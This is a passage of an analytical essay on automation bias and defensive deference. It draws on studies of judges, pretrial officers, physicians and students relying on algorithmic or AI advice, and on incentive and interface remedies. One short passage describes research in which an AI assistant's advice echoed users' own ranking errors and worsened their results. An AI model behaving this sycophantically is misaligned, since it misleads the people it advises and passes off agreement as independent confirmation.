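Many judges depart from recommendations so often that overreliance does not seem to be their main problem. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan describe a lawsuit over bail in Harris County, Texas, in which a federal judge found that judges there had gone against the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

Angelova and colleagues asked whether such overrides improve decisions. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges had long received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. A judge who detains more people will see less crime among those released, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but cases reached judges more or less at random, so they could estimate this from similar defendants whom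 more lenient judges had released.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

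These results mean that when one of the 90% doubts a recommendation but follows it anyway, out of fear or for any other reason, the decision is on average better than an override would have been. Only the best judges regularly have information that justifies overriding. A judge can still err in both directions, overriding good advice in one case and following bad advice in the next.

Fear of blame may also explain some bad overrides. After hearing a case in which police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime, the worse judges detained more low-risk people, and misconduct did not fall as a result. Angelova and colleagues describe this as an overreaction to a vivid event, meaning that the judges overestimated the next defendant's risk. Albright suggests that judges may instead face more blame for leniency after such a crime because the public is watching. As with deference,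 we cannot tell from the decisions alone which explanation is right.

Other professions show a similar mixture. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment.

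Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. This evidence too concerns guidelines written by people, but it is more suggestive of defensive deference, because doctors who follow a guideline for their patients but ignore it at home may be following it at work to protect themselves. But doctors also know more about medicine, as Angelova and colleagues point out, and may have good reasons to depart from a general rule in their own case.

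### A tool that judges ignored

Judges in Pennsylvania mostly overlooked a new sentencing tool rather than overriding it. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal judges about the tool, which the state introduced in 2020 to estimate whether a person would reoffend. Only two said they regularly looked at its output, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected what they did. Another judge did not believe the tool was in use in the county and phoned a supervisor during the interview to check. The state's figures showed no change in the decisions the tool was meant to influence.

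Several judges worried about racial bias or about reducing a person to a number, but Pruss argues that distrust was a secondary reason, since most judges supported using data in court and some praised other risk tools. After years of public criticism, the state had stopped showing judges the risk score. The form showed only the words "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk, meant as a recommendation to order a background report. Many judges found those reports unhelpful, and ordering one could keep a defendant in jail for another two months.

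A tool like this does not recommend a sentence, so it gives a judge no recommendation to trust and little to cite in defense of a decision. A critic would also struggle to show that a judge had ignored a warning. The Pennsylvania judges' behavior is therefore weak evidence about what happens when there is a clear recommendation at the top of the file. It does show that researchers cannot assume overreliance just because an institution has installed a tool.

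### How judges explain their use of scores

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts in 2022 and 2023 and found that they cited risk scores selectively. At the start of hearings, judges often announced that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score did not suit them, they said "despite the risk score" and gave another reason for their decision.

One judge, whom the study calls Judge Hall, said that when a victim wanted a defendant in jail and the score favoured release, he would tell the court that the statute and the score guided him. "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification," he said. This is good evidence that judges value scores as a way to defend their decisions. But Judge Hall seems to have wanted to release the defendant anyway, and nothing suggests that he doubted the score, so this is not an example of defensive deference.

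Cover can therefore help professionals act on their own judgment, as well as lead them to set it aside. A judge who thinks release is right but fears criticism in the press may feel able to order it only because a score supports it. Esthappan concludes that judges mostly used scores to justify harsh decisions, though Judge Hall's example concerns a lenient one.

The judges had good reason to fear being lenient. In one county, they described a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that might put them in the next day's paper. Esthappan notes that judges risk public anger if they release someone against a score and the person is arrested again, but face no political consequences for detaining someone against a score. This matches McLaughlin and Spiess's expectation that penalties for needless caution are usually smaller.

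Other judges described something closer to automation bias. Judge Brown said that when he was in a hurry, he went straight to the score in a file and skipped the rest. On other days he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, skipping the rest of the file is automation bias only if he had time to read it.

Some judges were confident enough to disregard both high and low scores. Judge Garcia would dismiss a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because it reflected an old criminal record. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, Garcia detained a man with a low score because his gun had an extended magazine. A judge like Garcia may misjudge the risk, but she is neither trusting the tool blindly nor following it to protect herself.

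### Pretrial officers who fear being blamed for a release

A pretrial officer can often change a risk tool's recommendation before a judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) spoke to 74 people involved in the pretrial process across the United States, most of them in Virginia. Officers in Virginia can formally override the tool's recommendation if they explain why in writing, but under state guidelines they should do so in no more than 15% of cases.

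Several officers overrode the tool's advice to release people charged with rape, murder or child sexual abuse, because of how releasing them would look. One said of a rape case that he would recommend detention even when the tool did not, "because I don't want it to come back on me". If the judge then released the man, the decision would be the judge's. Fear of blame led these officers to override the tool, which is the opposite of defensive deference.

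Detention is usually the safer choice for the official making the decision, so following a recommendation to detain also protects the official. Following a recommendation to release is riskier, and the official has to decide whether the recommendation offers enough protection from blame. The Virginia officers thought it did not, but Kentucky's judges may have thought, at least for a while, that a law passed by the legislature protected them enough.

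A study that counted only how often officials follow a tool's advice could miss the effect of fear of blame. If that fear led officials to accept more advice to detain and reject more advice to release, the overall rate of agreement might hardly change.

Not every override was defensive. One officer recommended jail for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released. Another never overrode the tool, because she believed it gave the best results when people left it alone. Records understate how often officers interfere with the tool. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to a cutoff, he would change the answers about employment or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers.

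The closest thing to defensive deference in these interviews was a disclaimer. One agency began printing a notice on every report after prosecutors blamed its staff for the tool's advice. The notice said that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect anyone's personal or professional opinion. Staff could then pass on advice they disagreed with and make clear that it was not their own opinion. However, the notice does not show how often they disagreed, and the judge still made the final decision.

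### Doctors' legal fears

Doctors gave more mixed accounts. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) showed ten physicians a picture of an imaginary AI system that recommended drug doses and asked what mistakes the system and its users might make. The researchers didn't mention the law, so that any legal worries would come from the physicians themselves.

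One physician wondered what a lawyer would think of a record showing that the physician had rejected the AI's advice. Another said that following an institution's guidelines "protects you from liability", and an AI's recommendation might eventually offer similar protection. Mansi and Riedl also cite an older survey in which 78% of US physicians strongly agreed that relying on clinical judgment instead of tests was becoming riskier. If doctors come to see an AI as one more test, that belief would make them more likely to follow it.

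Yet most of the ten physicians said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, partly because following it might expose them to more liability. They expected to be held responsible for the outcome either way and felt safer with a decision they could defend as their own. Their view of the legal risk conflicts with the juror experiments, in which following an AI was usually safer for the doctor.

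All ten also worried that physicians would rely on the AI without thinking. One said that on busy days it was tempting to "not have to think about things anymore". This is a fear of automation bias, and it came from people who planned to trust their own judgment but expected it to fail under pressure. Doctors' predictions about how they would use an imaginary system are a poor guide to how they will use a real one. In the experiment with CORA, some physicians gave up correct answers they had already committed to.

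### What interviews can show about motive

Interviews are the most direct way to learn what blame people expect. They can also uncover behaviour that records don't show, such as an officer changing the answers used to calculate a score. Admissions that make the speaker look bad deserve particular weight. Judge Hall gained nothing by saying that he used scores as a justification, and neither did the officer who admitted to protecting himself.

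Judges' denials that they follow risk tools against their own judgment deserve less weight, because judges take pride in their independence. One told Pruss that the voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". Nine of her 15 judges remarked that judges do not like being told what to do, though none of the nine thought this applied to them. Judges who see themselves as independent are unlikely to say that they jailed someone they considered harmless because a computer recommended it. Those who agreed to talk may also be unusual, since only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and she suspects that they knew more about risk tools than most.

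Even an honest answer does not show that a motive changed a decision. A judge who fears newspaper criticism and cites the score might have made the same decision without the fear or the score. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews do not measure how the use of scores affected who went to jail.

In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a tool's recommendations, but only 63% said they always or often agreed with its scores. This suggests that at least some judges often decide as the tool recommends without often agreeing with its scores. They may want protection from blame, or they may reach the same decision for reasons unrelated to the score.

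## Which training and design measures reduce automation bias?

Judge Brown told Esthappan that he went straight to the risk score when he was in a hurry. Good training or a better-designed screen might lead him to read more of the file. Such measures can prompt people to check a system's output, make checking easier, or correct their beliefs about the system, but they do not change the consequences for someone who overrides it.

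### Teaching people about automation bias

In a second flight experiment for her NASA report, Skitka tested several measures at once. Of the 144 students, 48 completed four simulated flights alone and the rest did so in crews of two. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directions, and the students again knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

Skitka told some students they could check the aid's directions against the instruments, and told others they must. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every direction.

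| What students learned beforehand | Wrong directions followed (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and how the two kinds of error happen | 2.59 |

Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of wrong directions they followed by about a third. The instruction to check made no significant difference by itself, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of a possible six.

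When the aid gives a wrong direction, a trained student has a cue to check it. When the aid misses an event, nothing changes on its part of the screen, so she notices only if she has kept watching the gauges. The "Verify" prompt probably failed because it came with every direction, right or wrong, so students couldn't use it to judge when to be careful. The second crew member had to solve multiplication problems while helping to watch the instruments. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing.

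The students flew immediately after the training, when they had just heard which mistakes the researchers were interested in, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directions. Skitka reports only how they handled the aid's errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether training also made them slower or less willing to follow correct directions.

This kind of training helps people who would not otherwise have checked the AI's output. It does little for the worried radiologist, who already understands what a commission error is and can still make one.

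### Recent trials of AI training

Learning about an AI's weaknesses can make people reject its good advice too. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it well. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

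Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Students who took longer over a decision similarly accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

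Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong answers but went on to solve the puzzle in only 22 of those cases. Knowing that the AI has failed is little help to a person who can't do the task alone.

Practice may reduce automation bias more than reading does. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how language models fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and improving the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information, which tended to produce poor answers.

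Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% of those who had not. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the others (74.4% and 79.2%). After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems. They seem to have shown better judgment rather than general suspicion.

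Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomizing individual students, and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test. The 116 students in the analysis may therefore have differed in more than whether they attended the workshop. Accepting a poor prompt also differs from accepting wrong advice.

Longer training doesn't always prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had all taken a 20-hour AI course. The course may still have helped, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

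Simply urging people to be sceptical may do harm. Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary on the website of the research group TRR 318.

People may learn more from seeing where a system goes wrong. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question and adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy within a few rounds. Such feedback is rare in ordinary use, because people mostly ask an AI about things they don't know and may learn the answer late or never. Employers could create it deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)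 mentions "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether their staff rely too much on AI. These drills could also train staff if, for example, a hospital planted known errors and afterwards showed radiologists which ones they had missed.

It is unclear how long any of these benefits last. Skitka tested people immediately, as did Puppart and Aru, while Clerc and colleagues tested them after two days. The attention account of automation bias gives a reason to expect the benefits to fade, because people return from training to a system that is usually right, so most of their checks find nothing.

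### Answering before seeing the advice

An interface can hide the AI's advice until the person has recorded an answer, so that she looks at the evidence before the advice can anchor her judgment. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that interrupt quick acceptance in this way. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, these measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have.

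Forcing measures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy thinking hard. If an interface requires an answer before it shows the AI's, a person in a hurry may type a guess and then replace it with the AI's answer.

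Carefully considering an answer before seeing the AI's does not prevent strong automation bias. The physicians who used CORA committed to an answer first, but some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. People who answer first still have to decide whether to trust their own answer or the AI's when the two differ.

Another approach is to make people consider why a suggestion might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a study in which this reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, the measures that worked best were often the most frustrating, and outside the laboratory, staff can find ways around a step they dislike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so forcing them to do the work themselves removes some of the benefit.

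The AI should also not see the person's first answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario before an AI assistant advised them. The more mistakes a person's first ranking contained, the more the assistant's advice tended to contain. When the assistant repeated a person's mistakes, the final ranking was worse. People may mistake the assistant's agreement for independent confirmation when it partly repeats their own answer.

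Someone who already doubts the advice has a first answer in mind, so asking her for it does not help her think. If the system records her answer, it might affect how others judge her later.

### Showing when the AI is unsure

An uncertainty display can show people which recommendations to check, whereas a warning that applies to every recommendation gives them no reason to check one more carefully than another. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that the AI introduced with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording.

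The earlier example of a worker shows why this could help. She never checked a system that was wrong 6% of the time, because a check took one point of effort and saved only 0.6 points on average. Suppose the system now marks a fifth of its recommendations as uncertain, and 22% of these are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 6%. But checking an uncertain recommendation now saves 2.2 points on average, so she checks only those and finds 73% of the errors.

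Displaying the AI's confidence works only if the AI is wrong more often when the displayed confidence is low. The display also makes high-confidence errors harder to catch, because it gives the worker a new reason not to check them.

People may also take cues as signs of confidence when they aren't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photos with one of the technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

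People who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing disagreement did not change people's decisions. Trusting agreement was somewhat reasonable, because it probably is a sign of accuracy in many real systems. But disagreement would be a useful warning in those systems, and participants did not act on it.

An uncertainty display might help someone who defers defensively more than other measures would. If the file shows that the AI was unsure, a radiologist can cite that to justify overriding it. By the same reasoning, a display of 99% confidence could make an override harder to defend, so a radiologist who doubted the advice might be more likely to follow it.

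### Explaining the advice

Developers often add explanations so that people can spot faulty reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task. Checking a highlighted route through a maze, for instance, is easier than solving the maze. But a fluent paragraph about a diagnosis may be as hard to check as the diagnosis itself, and people may simply take it as a sign that the AI is competent.

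Mishra and colleagues also gave some participants written explanations. These led people to follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them recognise its errors. Accuracy still improved because the AI was right three times out of four.

The same increase in reliance is less useful when the AI is often wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Their AI was originally 98% accurate, but they altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's answer. On average, participants changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

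People who found the AI more transparent, in that they felt they understood how it reached its answers, made more switches of both kinds. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the reasons for the harmful ones. Among people who trusted the AI equally, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs went with more harmful switches. The link through these beliefs was stronger, so greater perceived transparency went with more reliance on wrong advice overall.

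This evidence against explanations is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw explanations, but not how transparent they found the AI or how much they trusted it. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), and that correlation could be due to chance. Participants also answered the questions about trust and responsibility after finishing the task, so following the AI may have led some of them to judge it more responsible.

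The finding about responsibility resembles the link Skitka found between off-loading responsibility and following wrong directions. Nobody was going to blame participants for misjudging a car's value, so those who held the AI responsible had probably left the checking to it rather than tried to protect themselves from blame.

Showing people sources may reduce automation bias more than giving them explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, whereas sources made people more likely to accept correct ones and less likely to accept incorrect ones. Sources let people check a suggestion against something other than the AI's own account. But people still have to read the sources well. Physicians who used CORA switched to wrong answers that a source seemed to support.

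An explanation could make a person who already doubts the AI's advice either more or less likely to override it. It might reveal a specific mistake that she can cite when she overrides the AI, but a persuasive explanation of wrong advice also gives her a better excuse for having followed it.

### Changing how much work it takes to reject advice

Many interfaces let people accept a suggestion with one click but require more work to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work by having 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and decided whether the AI's figure for a particular year and type of emission was correct. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

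People who had to type a correction rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They accepted more wrong ones, as we would expect if they were avoiding work, but also more right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), although the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Having to find the right figure may have shown some people that the AI's was correct.

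Extra work can therefore cause deference even when no one risks blame. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge whether the AI is right and another could correct its errors, so that nobody saves work by accepting a wrong figure. Making it as easy to override the AI as to accept its advice would also help people who doubt the advice, but only if the extra work was what stopped them from overriding it.

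In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already doing their best. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. People may need to be told about early errors to learn from them, since otherwise they have to notice the errors themselves.

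The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a misspelling, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions, and an easier interface does not supply that knowledge. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, accepting these errors is automation bias only if the person had the training to recognise them.

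### When rejecting more advice lowers accuracy

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with a negative attitude to AI were more accurate than people with a positive one. But the researchers scored only the last seven tables, and the AI was wrong in four of them. Someone who distrusts an AI will do well when it is wrong that often, but might do worse than others with a system that is nearly always right.

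An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose people are answering yes-or-no questions, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. They accept 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. After a training course, they accept 80% of right advice and 25% of wrong advice. The course has halved their overreliance, but its effect on their accuracy depends on the AI:

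| How often the AI is right | Accuracy before the course | Accuracy after the course |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| 95% | 88.0% | 79.8% |

The course improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. A course that helped people with one version of a system could therefore make them less accurate with the next, even though it changed their behaviour in the same way.

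Puppart and Aru's text had a worse tradeoff, reducing acceptance of wrong answers by 7 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 18. If these figures were exact, the text would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right less than 29% of the time, even if students solved every puzzle where they rejected a wrong answer. With only 36 students, the true figures could be quite different. Still, researchers need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because a test with only wrong advice would have made the text look mildly useful.

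Accuracy is also the wrong metric when one kind of error does more harm than another. In the nodule example, 1 in 100 of the system's all-clears is wrong, and a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless scan. A measure that makes radiologists reject more all-clears is worthwhile if it reduces their acceptance of wrong ones by at least five or six percentage points for every point it reduces their acceptance of correct ones. Teaching them which nodules the system tends to misjudge might achieve that, but a general warning about AI probably would not.

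### When the reason for deferring is a penalty

The worried radiologist has already examined the nodule closely and formed her own view, so she has done most of what these measures encourage. New information could still change her decision. She puts the chance of cancer at 17%, and the penalty she expects has raised her threshold for ordering a scan to slightly more than that. If a display showed that the system's confidence was low for this nodule and her estimate rose to 25%, she would order the scan. But if the expected penalty were twice as large, her threshold would be about 27%, and she would still discharge the patient.

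Training could also replace automation bias with defensive deference as the cause of the error. Suppose the trusting radiologist works in the same department and takes a course that teaches her to examine the edges of every nodule. She now sees the spikes and correctly estimates a 17% chance of cancer. She wants to override the system for the first time, but learns that she would have to justify this in writing and take the blame for a needless scan. If she discharges the patient after all, the hospital will count the same number of errors as before and may conclude that the course taught her nothing.

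Penalties for overriding the system also limit how much a better interface can help people who have stopped checking. The worker whose system was wrong 18% of the time stopped checking when her employer began deducting five points for every override, because checking was no longer quite worth the effort. An interface that halved the effort would make checking worthwhile again. But if she lost ten points for each override, the same as for acting on wrong advice, she would gain nothing by finding an error and would have no reason to check even if it took no effort.

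## Which changes to incentives reduce defensive deference?

The worried radiologist expects more blame for a needless scan if she orders it against the system's advice. A hospital or a legislature can remove this difference by penalizing people less for overriding the system or by protecting them less when they follow it. A system's designers can also change which recommendations it gives. In Aschauer and colleagues' experiment, managers stayed closer to a human expert's forecast when the rules excused them for doing so, which suggests that such rules matter. But the evidence for most of the specific remedies comes from economic models, not trials.

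### Reviewing agreements as well as overrides

The radiologist's department asks for a written justification only when someone overrides the system. Suppose its radiologists read 1,000 scans a month and override the system on 50, and the department reviews those 50. A radiologist can then avoid questions by agreeing with the system. If the department instead picked 50 of the 1,000 scans at random, every decision would have a 5% chance of review, and agreeing would no longer help a radiologist avoid questions.

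But the department would then review only two or three overrides a month, so it could miss a colleague who often overrides the system for bad reasons. It could instead choose cases by difficulty, for example by reviewing every nodule with spiky edges, whatever the radiologist decided.

Even if reviewers treat agreements and overrides alike, they can still distort decisions by punishing only one kind of error. The defensive judge's penalty of 5 for a harmful release against the algorithm's advice lowers his threshold for detention from 20% to 10%. If he faced the same penalty for harmful releases that the algorithm had recommended, its advice would no longer affect his threshold, but the threshold would be 10% for every defendant, so he would detain more people than before. By McLaughlin and Spiess's formula, it returns to 20% only if each needless detention also carries a penalty of 1.25,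 which makes a harmful release four times as bad for him as a needless detention, as it was originally. A court can't impose that penalty, because nobody learns which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the outcome

Reviewers can assess a judge's reasons for detaining someone even if they never learn what that person would have done if released. Judging the reasoning also protects people whose good decisions turn out badly. The radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 17%, so about 83 of every 100 scans she ordered for patients like this one would find no cancer. A department that looked only at results would count those 83 overrides as mistakes, even though they were correct decisions.

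Reviewers who know how a case ended will find it hard to ignore, so the department should hide the outcome from them. It should also hide the system's recommendation, at least at first, so that nobody gets credit just for agreeing with it.

Requiring people to give reasons can also backfire. If people must explain themselves only when they depart from a recommendation, as in Fildes and Goodwin's forecasting experiment, the requirement acts as a penalty for overriding. Natale (2025), in *Defensive medicine in the era of artificial intelligence*, warns that doctors may write excessive notes to justify either following or rejecting an AI. Asking for reasons only in the cases picked for review would limit the paperwork.

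### Recording the first judgment

A hospital could record what the radiologist thinks before she sees the system's answer. If she writes "suspicious edges, recommend scan" and then discharges the patient, the system's agreement with the discharge no longer protects her much from blame. The people who maintain the system can also see from the record that someone noticed a possible error.

In the nodule example, she counts a missed cancer as a harm of 19 and a needless scan as a harm of 1, plus a penalty of 3 if she ordered it against the system's advice. She therefore orders the scan only if she puts the chance of cancer above 4/23, or 17.4%. Her estimate is 16.8%, so she doesn't order it. If missing a cancer she had suspected in writing brings an extra penalty of 5, her threshold falls to 4/28, or 14.3%, and she orders the scan. Returning the threshold to 5%, its level without either penalty,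 would take an extra penalty of 57, three times the harm of the missed cancer itself. Removing the penalty of 3 for the needless scan would also return it to 5%.

The record can also discourage people from taking good advice. In Almog's study, freelancers switched to the AI's answer less often, and made more mistakes, when an evaluator could see them switching. A radiologist who expects criticism for changing her mind may stick to a wrong first answer, or make her first answer too vague to contradict a later one. But jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan once without the AI and again with it, so an early reading may protect a careful doctor in court.

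### Dropping targets for agreement

Some organisations limit how often their staff may override a system. Virginia's guidelines tell pretrial officers to override the risk tool in no more than 15% of cases. Once an officer reaches the limit, every further override counts against them, even a correct one. The right number of overrides also depends on the tool, so a limit set for a good tool will be too low if the tool gets worse. Officers can also avoid the limit by changing the answers they enter, as one of Riley's interviewees did near a cut-off.

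Agreement rates are also a poor measure of skill. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as judges who did worse. Where outcomes are known, an organisation learns more by tracking people's accuracy separately for the cases where they override and the cases where they agree.

### Protecting people who override for good reasons

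American pilots can report their own errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a licence suspension, as long as the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. A hospital could offer similar protection to staff who report that they followed advice they doubted. But the same terms would do little to protect staff who override advice, because an override is always deliberate and the overrides people fear most are those that end in harm.

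In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill, AB 2575, to protect health workers who override AI. Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that workers were in a "double bind" because they took the blame for following a wrong output and risked retaliation for overriding it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), barred employers from punishing a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on" a clinical AI's output. It also provided that a workplace policy of deferring to the AI did not count as a duty that a worker had to follow.

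The bill would have reduced the penalties employers impose for overriding an AI, but it would have done little about malpractice suits. The word "solely" also left employers room to punish an override by citing some other reason. Because the bill protected reliance as well, it aimed to make employers neutral between following the AI and overriding it.

Hospitals and doctors' groups opposed AB 2575. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition letter dated August 18, argued that a hospital could face liability for disciplining a clinician whose override had harmed a patient. The legislature then amended the bill three more times. The final version answered much of this objection by stating that workers still had to meet the standard of care and by letting employers present a failure to do so as their reason for discipline.

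Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, the day he signed several other limits on AI at work. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Under the bill, the Commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met those standards. Still, unless the Commissioner judges whether an override was reasonable, it is hard to decide whether a hospital punished a nurse for overriding the AI at all or for doing so carelessly. A panel of clinicians might be better able to decide.

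Protection for an override should depend on the reasons for it. In bail decisions, a rule that protected every override would also protect those made by the worse judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, who put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

### Recommending the cautious option less often

Designers can also reduce deference without changing anyone's rules. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm should make a particular recommendation less often once people become somewhat afraid to override it. If judges fear releasing someone against advice to detain, the algorithm should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise recommend detention.

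Making the algorithm recommend detention less often may not achieve much. In the simplest example in their paper, the judge and the algorithm each have a risk score for the defendant between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The defendant will reoffend if the scores add up to at least 1. The judge knows his own score but hears only "detain" or "release" from the algorithm. Suppose again that a harmful release does 4 units of harm and a needless detention does 1. The algorithm should then recommend detention in 50% of cases if the judge has no fear of overriding it, 48.5% if he expects a penalty of 5, and 44% if he is so afraid that he never overrides advice to detain. In that last case, lowering the rate to 44% undoes only about a ninth of the harm that his fear causes.

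The designers would also need to know how afraid the judges are. If they overestimated the fear, they would make the advice worse for judges who had been using it well.

### Withholding advice in uncertain cases

If a judge receives no recommendation and releases someone who then commits a crime, critics can't point to a warning he ignored. He therefore expects no extra penalty, and his threshold for detention returns to 20%.

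McLaughlin and Spiess consider two kinds of silence. In the first, an algorithm that used to answer only "detain" or "release" can also answer "don't know", so the judge learns when its evidence is mixed. In the example with two scores, this reduces total harm by a third if the judge doesn't fear a penalty for overriding advice, and by 36% if he never overrides advice to detain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the added information, and little from removing the penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that if a neutral answer carries no penalty, there is always a way to use it that leads to decisions at least as good as those of the person or the algorithm alone.

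In the second kind, the judge would normally see a full risk score, and the algorithm hides it when it falls in the middle of the range. This loses information, so it helps only if the penalty was doing more damage than the loss does. The paper illustrates this with another pair of scores between 0 and 1. The defendant's risk of reoffending is now the average of the judge's score and the algorithm's score, and a needless detention does as much harm as a harmful release. Suppose that a harmful release against a high algorithm score brings a penalty twice as bad as the error itself. A defensive judge then detains everyone with a high score, whatever he has learned in court. The table shows how many more errors he makes per 1,000 defendants than a judge who used both scores perfectly:

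| Risk scores withheld | Extra errors by a defensive judge | Extra errors by a judge without fear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0 |
| Those between about 40% and 60% | 7 | 3 |
| All | 42 | 42 |

Hiding the middle scores, which belong to about 41% of defendants, removes two-thirds of the damage from the judge's fear. He loses little because those scores are of little use in deciding what to do. Hiding every score would double his extra errors, because he would also lose the high and low scores, which are the most useful. Hiding any scores from a judge who was never afraid does harm.

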